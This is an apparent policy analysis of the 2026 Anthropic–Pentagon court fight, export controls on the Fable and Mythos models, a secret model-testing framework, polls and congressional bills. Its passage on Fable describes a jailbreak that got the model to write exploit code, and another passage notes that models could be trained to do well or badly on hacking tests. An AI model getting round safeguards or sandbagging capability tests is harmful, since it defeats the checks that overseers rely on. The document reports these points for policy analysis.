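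She thought the law's history supported the same reading, because Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that Congress's own words contradict the dictionary definition the majority used. This evidence is limited, because a law can cover more than the problem that prompted it, and in 2018 Congress chose the words "any person" when it could have copied "an adversary" from the older law. But that change does not settle the meaning of "manipulate", because Congress may have wanted to cover criminal gangs or bribed employees, who might sabotage a product without being adversaries in the usual sense.

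Henderson also objected that the majority's definition turned a risk into a certainty. If enforcing a restriction counts as manipulating a product, a company that announces a restriction and can enforce it is certain to manipulate the product. Congress was trying to protect agencies from harm they might not foresee, but the Pentagon had known Anthropic's terms from the beginning.

She concluded that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

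### Testing the warning

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon translation software. The contract forbids using the software in interrogations, and the software blocks any file marked as an interrogation record. The Pentagon accepts this for years. Then a new secretary demands that the company remove the restriction, and the company declines.

Under the majority's definition, the company is "any person", it has arranged the software's design, and the software denies a use. The secretary would still have to find that national security required the exclusion and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But judges who defer to him on national security might not examine either finding closely. The Pentagon could then refuse all of the company's products, including those with no restrictions, and keep them out of other contractors' work for the military.

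Under Henderson's definition, the secretary could let the contract expire and buy another translator, but he could not call the company a security risk for enforcing a condition everyone knew about.

The ruling would not extend to a boot maker that forbade soldiers to wear its boots at political rallies, because section 4713 covers only information technology. A translation company would be a harder case if its ban existed only in writing and its software would translate any file. The secretary would have to argue that the company might build the ban into a later version.

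OpenAI runs its own filters on the models it supplies to the Pentagon, so it appears to fit the majority's definition at least as well as Anthropic does. The Pentagon has no reason to designate OpenAI while the two agree, but Henderson's warning would apply if they disagreed about a filter. Still, the Pentagon has a practical reason for restraint, because companies that expect to be punished for a disagreement may stop offering it their best products.

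### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts disagreed about the definition of a supply chain risk because they were applying different statutes. But both applied the same First Amendment, so the difference in statutes doesn't explain why Lin found retaliation and the majority did not.

Lin and Katsas both argued from timing. Katsas stressed that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for two years, and Lin that it had tolerated the two restrictions for just as long. Amodei refused the clause and criticized it publicly in the same statement, so timing alone cannot show whether the refusal or the criticism led to the designation. Hegseth's earlier ultimatum supports Katsas, because it made the designation depend on the contract.

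But Lin was also judging Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's order to contractors, which were far broader than a refused term in a Pentagon contract could explain. If officials meant those orders to punish the company, it is reasonable to suspect the same motive behind the designation, which Hegseth announced in the same post. The majority reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which by itself looks more like an ordinary business decision.

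In April the same judges had noted that Amodei publicly called Pentagon statements "just straight up lies," and they took this as a sign of how far the relationship had deteriorated. That was a reasonable observation about trust, but it fits poorly with their later finding that the company's public statements had nothing to do with the Pentagon's decision.

The two courts also used the evidence differently. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim", because almost nothing in it suggested that Anthropic would sabotage anything. The appeals court majority needed to find only that Claude might not do what the Pentagon wanted, and Anthropic had said that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks.

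The courts disagreed about how much the question about a military operation mattered. Michael had written that the question raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Lin gave this little weight because nobody said Anthropic had tried to stop the operation. The majority thought the dispute gave the Pentagon a real reason for uncertainty, though Anthropic had suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

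The judges also disagreed about how far to trust the government. The majority said national security assessments call for "more deference", while Lin refused to accept an "empty invocation of national security". Supreme Court precedent gives some support to both positions. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Court accepted the government's security reasons for a travel ban despite the president's hostile remarks about Muslims. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it. According to an analysis in Just Security, neither decision settles what judges should do when officials may be using national security as a pretext.

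The analysis suggested that courts defer to the military's expertise but not to a pretext, which seems right. Generals know more than judges about whether a model is suitable for war. But they have no special knowledge of why Hegseth chose a security designation over ending a contract, and judges routinely examine motives.

### What remains in force

Neither ruling cancels the other. The Pentagon's main restriction on Claude survived, but the broader orders of 27 February did not.

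| Who | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon | The section 4713 designation stands, so it can refuse to buy from Anthropic. Lin canceled the section 3252 designation. |
| Contractors working for the Pentagon | They may not use Anthropic as a subcontractor on that work. |
| The same contractors' other business | They may use Claude. Lin canceled Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings with Anthropic. |
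| Civilian agencies | They may buy Claude or choose another supplier under the ordinary rules. Lin barred the agencies in her injunction from carrying out Trump's order. |

A civilian agency could still exclude Claude under section 4713, but its head would have to make a separate decision and give written reasons. The D.C. Circuit's ruling would make that decision easier to defend.

Contractors may find it hard to separate the work on which they can use Claude from the work on which they can't. At an engineering firm that designs parts for airliners and fighter jets, for example, programmers may use Claude on the airliners but not on the jets, although the same people may work on both and share code. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.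 The designation does not require that, but a cautious company might find it cheaper than checking every project. Anthropic could therefore lose some of the customers that Lin's ruling was supposed to protect.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider or, failing that, all the court's active judges to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its main complaint, that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicted with earlier decisions and with Lin's.

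The phrase "virtually unchecked" slightly overstates the secretary's power. The secretary must still give written reasons, the product must be information technology, and the supplier can go to court. But if an openly stated restriction is enough to make a supplier a risk, and judges defer on whether excluding that supplier is necessary, those checks will stop few secretaries who are determined to act.

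Seventeen former national security officials supported the request in a brief filed on 20 October. The group included Avril Haines, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, who had all held senior posts under Democratic presidents, as well as people who had served Republicans. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they called the Pentagon's procedure a "sham process" because Hegseth had announced the penalty on social media before his staff produced a formal justification. They also warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", since Congress gave this court alone the power to review such designations. No other appeals court is likely to get a chance to disagree, though the Supreme Court could still overrule the decision.

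The former officials also complained that the Pentagon had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon says it doesn't want that capability and objects only to a supplier imposing a ban. This weakens the complaint as a legal argument, but it also makes it harder to see why removing the ban was so urgent.

Technology companies worry about the ruling for commercial reasons. CCIA argued that it turns a protection against foreign spying into a way to pressure suppliers over contract terms. Most business software has acceptable-use terms, so a future secretary might object to those of a company that has never thought about autonomous weapons. The government can reply that it has used this power against only one American company, after months of negotiation, and that a military needs to know its tools will work.

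Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse expected one here because in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Those cases show that the judges are willing to do this, but not how often they let such rulings stand.

The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. If it agreed to rehear the case, its rules would normally cancel the September judgment. The designation would still stay in force unless the judges also suspended it or Hegseth withdrew it.

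## Government control of advanced models, April to November 2026

While government lawyers were telling judges that Anthropic endangered military systems, other officials were asking the company for help. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computers that the company would not offer it to the public. The administration had begun its term by revoking Biden's reporting rules for AI developers, but by July it was deciding when two companies could release their best models.

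### Mythos and the 17 April meeting

Most large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider crash a computer or take it over. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use because of its reputation for security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Mythos found nearly all the flaws without human guidance and often wrote the code to exploit them.

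Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling its product this powerful, but it named specific flaws, which the software's maintainers had already patched.

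Anthropic also discussed the model's offensive and defensive uses with officials. Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic CEO Meets White House Over Mythos AI*, a business website's summary of other reporting, says the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of the biggest banks to discuss the model. On 17 April Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A source in Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) said the problem had reached Wiles because "everyone's complaining". The White House said afterward that they had discussed "shared approaches and protocols" and the balance between innovation and safety, according to Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House* reported that any deal would probably give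 civilian agencies access to Mythos but leave out the Pentagon.

Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cited two anonymous sources who said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos Preview, though Reuters could not verify this. The section 4713 designation was in force at the time. The Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Claude, which explains why an office might keep an old model, but not why the NSA would adopt a new one. If the sources were right, the risk Hegseth had described did not deter the agency from using Mythos.

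### The order of 2 June

Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that in late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on advanced models, then abruptly postponed the signing. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before outside companies got it, while some in the industry wanted 14 days. On 2 June Trump signed a version with a 30-day period, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

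In the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the NSA and other agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", organizations that the developer and the government choose together for early access. The public could wait longer than 30 days, since the partners get the model first.

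All of this was voluntary. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorized a mandatory license or preclearance. The White House also denied overseeing AI models, which it said would be "government overreach", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. A writer in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have gone further without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and ten days later the Commerce Department relied on an existing one.

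### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners and released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block requests resembling cyberattacks.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, so officials had some reason to take its warning seriously.

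An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw its new model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who required a license before any foreign national could use either model. By about 10 p.m. Fable was offline for everyone.

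David Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway. Anthropic answered that the government had explicitly approved the release. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and that this one had exposed only minor flaws that were already known.

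Anthropic later tested that claim. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's research at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. This is good evidence that the jailbreak had not released Mythos's special abilities. It does less to address officials' fear that a company so sure of its own judgment would also be slow to act on a worse jailbreak.

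Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports another grievance from the White House, which said officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organization with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organization was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing a threat.

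Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. On 26 June Commerce let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. He kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke its promises.

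### How an export rule can work as a license

Congress gave the Commerce Department power over exports, not over what American companies sell at home. Lutnick's letter nevertheless took Fable away from Americans, in four steps:

1. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. It had often sent such "is informed" letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.
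2. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".
3. Lutnick treated access to the models as an export and applied the requirement to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees.
4. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

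For example, Anthropic would have needed an export license to let a Canadian programmer on a work visa in Ohio use Fable, and it couldn't tell that programmer from an American colleague. In practice, it therefore needed a license to offer the model to anyone.

The legal basis for the restriction was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, but he restricted access for nearly every foreigner. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and Fable's users send it questions and get answers over the internet without receiving the model itself.

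The government's best reply is that a rival can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing it. But engineers can also work out, with a lot of effort, how a finished program was written, and the deemed export rule still exempts finished programs. In May 2025, the administration rescinded a Biden rule that created an export category for the files that make up a model. Keeping that rule might have given the administration a firmer basis.

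In a letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling a new technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. At least one company sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

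### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, but Commerce never sent the company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. It said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default". It launched the model publicly on 9 July, after the administration approved. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

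OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that this threat made the system "voluntary" in name only. It accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to court review. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and open legal process. Both therefore object more to how the administration used this power than to the government having it.

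Officials finished the testing framework by 1 August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). They did not publish it. Sources cited in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public does not know where the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be. A small developer therefore can't easily tell whether its next model will need a review. It is also unclear whether allied governments can be partners.

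Some of this secrecy is sensible. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and hostile governments would learn which abilities the agency was worried about. These risks don't explain why officials would hide the list of participating companies or the legal authority for the framework. Protect Democracy, a legal nonprofit, sued four government offices on 1 September for records on both (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

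The exclusion of open models, which anyone can download, is harder to defend on safety grounds. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and its developer can't recall it, so a government worried about hacking has more reason to test it before release. Weak open models wouldn't need a separate exclusion, because a threshold based on ability would already leave them out. Staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang champions open models, took part in the meetings, but nobody has shown that Nvidia caused the exclusion.

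### Why officials changed course

Officials may have come to accept part of the case for AI safety while still disliking the people who made it. The timing supports this, since the White House invited Amodei in ten days after the Mythos announcement, while the government was still fighting his company in court. Many safety researchers had also been asking for what the government now wanted, which was to test models for dangerous abilities before release. One official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so the government could first make sure its security agencies' defenses were strong enough.

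But officials accepted only a narrow part of it. The test in Trump's order measures hacking ability and leaves out biological weapons and the possible loss of human control over AI. In September, when company heads called for slower development, Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax. Officials believed in a danger that Anthropic had demonstrated on real software, and they could do so without any interest in effective altruism or the far future.

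A less generous explanation is that officials wanted power over the companies more than they wanted safe models. They often talked about obedience. A week after the controls, Trump told Axios (2026) that he had seen Anthropic as a threat "a week ago, maybe", but no longer did, because Amodei had "responded very responsibly". On 1 September Lutnick said, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026). A source familiar with the administration's thinking had suggested that a change of attitude might be enough if Anthropic couldn't stop every jailbreak. The secrecy and the lack of any agreed test before Lutnick sent his letter also fit this explanation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether officials feared Fable or wanted to crush a company they disliked.

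However, even a regulator concerned only with safety would trust an airline more if it grounded a faulty plane when asked. The government also restricted OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and it let Fable return after 18 days. Officials who mainly wanted to ruin Anthropic would probably have kept the restrictions in place for longer. A senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. That account is self-serving, and the Anthropic source who described the 90-minute deadline said the government gave no details of the threat.

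The administration's contradictions are easier to explain if its offices wanted different things. Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept his terms, the Treasury wanted to protect banks, and the NSA wanted a tool for finding flaws. Offices also competed for control of the reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the June order. Sacks and a White House official both denied that the export controls were related to the Pentagon dispute. In September Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic, while Emil Michael was still defending the Pentagon's label.

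Personnel changes explain less. Sacks, the loudest critic of AI regulation in 2025, was no longer the White House's AI czar by mid-June, but he publicly supported the export controls, so his departure probably did not remove an obstacle to them. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown took over more of the company's contact with the White House and spoke several times with Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Axios credits him with much of the improvement in relations. Brown may have made it easier for officials to lift the controls, but the White House had begun talking to Anthropic in April because of what Mythos could do to the software that banks and government agencies use.

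## Congress, campaign money and public opinion in 2026

Polls from February and March 2026 suggest that most Americans wanted people to control AI weapons and were wary of mass surveillance. They agreed less about whether a company should be able to impose such limits on the military. Members of Congress began writing their own limits, but none had become law by late October. AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the November elections.

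### What the polls asked

On 25 February, two days before the ban, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 percent wanted a person to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with no difference between the parties. A smaller majority, 53 percent, would let AI companies restrict how customers use their technology. But 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so many were probably forming an opinion as they answered.

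For Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), pollsters told voters that Anthropic limits military uses to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth thinks AI companies have a duty to support national defense without conditions. Voters sided with Anthropic by 47 percent to 31. The firm writes that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but Republicans backed Hegseth by 62 percent to 14. Its description of the question also favors Anthropic, because it omits that the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses.

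Anthropic had more public support on surveillance than on weapons. Data for Progress asked likely voters whether the government should be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports that 53 percent said no for military operations and 66 percent, including a narrow majority of Republicans, said no for analyzing Americans' personal data. Demand Progress campaigns against government surveillance, so it had a stake in the result.

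Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which used plainer wording and did not mention Anthropic, found less support for restrictions on surveillance.

| Question | Who answered | Overall result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|
| May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons? (ITIF) | 1,976 adults, 25 February | 53% yes; 29% would require full military access | Yes: Democrats 58%, Republicans 43% |
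| Do you side with Anthropic or Hegseth? (Change Research) | 1,541 registered voters, 8–12 March | Anthropic 47%, Hegseth 31% | Anthropic–Hegseth: Democrats 78–4, independents 60–17, Republicans 14–62 |
| May the government force companies to let it analyze Americans' personal data without restriction? (Demand Progress) | 1,251 likely voters, 6–8 March | 66% no | No: independents 76%, Republicans 52% |
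| Should the military use AI to select targets? (Quinnipiac University) | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March | 36% support, 51% oppose | Support–oppose: Democrats 20–72, Republicans 56–27 |
| Should the military use AI in surveillance "for security purposes"? (Quinnipiac University) | The same 1,397 adults | 45% support, 44% oppose | Support–oppose: Democrats 30–60, Republicans 61–23 |

Public support for surveillance depended heavily on how pollsters described it. When ITIF asked about AI-powered mass surveillance, 54 percent called it too dangerous and 30 percent thought it necessary. When Quinnipiac left out the word "mass" and gave security as the reason for the surveillance, respondents split evenly.

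Naming Hegseth probably affected the answers too. Just before the ban, 44 percent of Republicans who knew about the dispute thought it necessary to penalize Anthropic, while 39 percent called this overreach. By the time of the Change Research poll, Trump had called the company "radical left," and the poll question named his defense secretary. The two polls used different questions and surveyed different groups, so the difference between their results does not measure how many Republicans changed their minds.

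People also became more favorable to military AI when they heard about a particular use. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults answering open questions. After hearing about Anthropic's refusal, most opposed using AI in war. When they then heard that the military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, at a speed impossible without it, the largest group approved. In a Gallup survey described in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), Americans opposed developing autonomous AI weapons by 48 percent to 39, but they too became more favorable when asked to suppose that another country was building them.

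Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that proposed the five-second minimum for approving targets, paid for a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March. Morning Consult asked what the government should do if a company refuses to allow the two uses. In the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 41 percent chose negotiating limits, 16 percent chose banning the company from doing business in the country, 12 percent chose requiring it to allow the uses and 31 percent were not sure. The options did not include ending the contract and buying from another company, which many of Anthropic's defenders thought was the right response, so the result is poor evidence of what the public thought Hegseth should have done.

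The group was not neutral either. Rocco (2026) acknowledged in *New Poll* that its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation.

The results of online polls can also depend on which company supplies the respondents. EMI Research Solutions (2026) asked whether AI firms should work with the government on national security and found 31 percent in favor and 32 percent against, but support ranged from 22 to 42 percent depending on the supplier. Quinnipiac avoided this problem by calling random phone numbers.

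### The bills

If Congress had banned both uses, Anthropic and the Pentagon would have had little left to dispute, because a contract for "all lawful uses" would have excluded those uses. The Pentagon could have had the clause it wanted without Anthropic giving up its restrictions.

Democratic senators began working on this within weeks. Adam Schiff of California was drafting limits by 11 March, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). He and others hoped to put them in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy law. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) calls it one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, so senators can try to add text from bills that would never get a vote on their own.

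Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March. The bill would ban using AI to monitor people in the United States without an individualized legal basis, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). This rule is clearer than Anthropic's ban on "mass" surveillance, and in one way stricter. Under the bill, investigators in the submarine base example could not have used Claude to search the residents' movements without legal grounds concerning each resident.

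Slotkin's bill set looser limits on weapons. The defense secretary could have allowed autonomous lethal force by signing a waiver himself, so Hegseth could have approved weapons for which Anthropic refused to supply Claude. But according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the bill would have required the Pentagon to show that such a system made no more errors than trained people. A weapon that performed like the Maven Smart System in early tests would not have met this standard, because Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and only 30 percent of the time in snow.

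Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, came closest to writing both of Anthropic's restrictions into law. Her bill of 2 June would have prohibited mass domestic surveillance with AI and the development of fully autonomous offensive weapons, according to Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026). It would have allowed defensive systems, which fits the missile defense exception Anthropic says it offered. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that the bill had no cosponsors when she announced it and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defense bill.

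If surveillance was the last obstacle on 27 February, as the anonymous account of the final phone call suggests, Slotkin's bill might have been enough for a deal. According to Newswav, the Pentagon said it already complied with the limits she wanted. In that case, her bill would mainly have stopped it from changing its practice later.

### The defense bill

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft with much milder rules. They mostly follow a bill by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, Arms Control Today reported, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*, Slotkin said the base text also included some of her own language, which she saw as a sign of bipartisan agreement.

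The draft would write into law the senior review of autonomous weapons, which now exists only in Directive 3000.09. Hegseth could not then abolish the review by rewriting the directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

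These rules would not have settled the dispute. They keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", allow autonomous weapons that pass the review and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. They are also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft thought it misleading to suggest that even the stricter proposals would "prohibit" military AI.

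Just Security points out that none of the bills from senators of both parties specifies how much time or information a person must have when checking a target. The military reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first day of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds, though people may have spent longer on each one because several teams can work at once.

The House version covers a use that Anthropic's restrictions did not. In committee, lawmakers sought to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This could affect a system like Maven, where Claude proposed targets and people approved them. The committee passed its bill 44 to 12. All the votes against came from Democrats, but they are weak evidence of opposition to the AI rules, because members had debated more than 900 amendments on subjects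 including the war with Iran and the Pentagon's name, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

By 15 October, the full House had passed its 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits on military AI (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026).

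Senators paid less attention to the punishment of suppliers. Field (2026) mentions new frameworks for supply chain risk among the proposals in the defense bills, but the main AI bills regulate how the Pentagon uses a model rather than when it may label the model's maker a supply chain risk. To prevent another case like Anthropic's, Congress could change a few words in section 4713 so that it covers only someone who would "maliciously" manipulate a product. A supplier's openly stated restriction would then no longer be enough to justify that label.

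### Money and the midterms

Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were major backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that began in August 2025. The network wanted a single, light set of national AI rules to replace state laws, and said it had raised $125 million in 2025. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards. Carson, whose other organization paid for the March poll, leads the group with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman.

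Anthropic made the donation two weeks before the ban, while it was still negotiating with the Pentagon. The donation was a legitimate way to seek the laws Amodei said he wanted, and a more democratic one than relying on contract terms. It also gave the White House another reason to see Anthropic as a political opponent. The contribution was less than a sixth of what the other side had announced.

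Voters had doubts about the industry paying for these campaigns. In an April survey reported in Politico's *Poll* (2026), 44 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too quickly. Officials revived the attack on effective altruists and "doomers" in September, less than two months before the vote, but probably few voters understood it. Most people in the Slingshot interviews had little to say about particular AI companies, let alone the philosophy of their founders. Donors, technology investors and congressional staff were more likely to recognize the terms.

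Democrats won both houses of Congress in November by wide margins. Candidates from both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Military AI was not a main theme. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

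Transformer also concluded that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. That conclusion may help persuade politicians that they can safely support AI rules, but it does not show that the money or the issue won any seats. A group can improve its record by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway, and in a year with a large swing to the Democrats, any group that backed more Democrats would look successful. The senators who wrote most of the military AI bills will be in the majority from January 2027, though Trump can still veto bills they pass.

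### Anthropic's allies in court

Many different groups objected to the designation in the D.C. Circuit. They included former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic moral theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the American Federation of Teachers, as well as the free speech and libertarian groups that also backed Anthropic in California. Retired senior officers joined at the emergency stage. Leon Panetta, a defense secretary under President Obama, filed a brief with a security think tank. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, filed one with a group that included the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed as individuals.

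The government had one supporter on the docket, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Anthropic lost despite this imbalance, which is some evidence of how unusual the designation was but little evidence of whether it was legal.

These groups took part for different reasons. Four technology trade associations worried about their members' government contracts. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) says contractors had spent weeks studying social media posts and shifting official statements to work out whether they had to rebuild products that contained Claude. A company could want that confusion to end without caring whether the Pentagon used AI for surveillance. The coalition is therefore better evidence of opposition to the punishment than of support for Anthropic's restrictions.

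### The Republican split

Republicans were more divided over AI regulation than over Hegseth's quarrel with Anthropic. Sacks and many technology investors wanted to block state AI laws, but populists such as Marsha Blackburn defended them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who had introduced an AI bill, complained to Politico about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from dealing with their own problems.

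Trump's voters did not clearly take either side. In the same report, 59 percent of them wanted the federal government to set AI rules and 24 percent preferred the states. That supports a national standard, but those who prefer federal rules may not want Washington to block state laws without setting its own.

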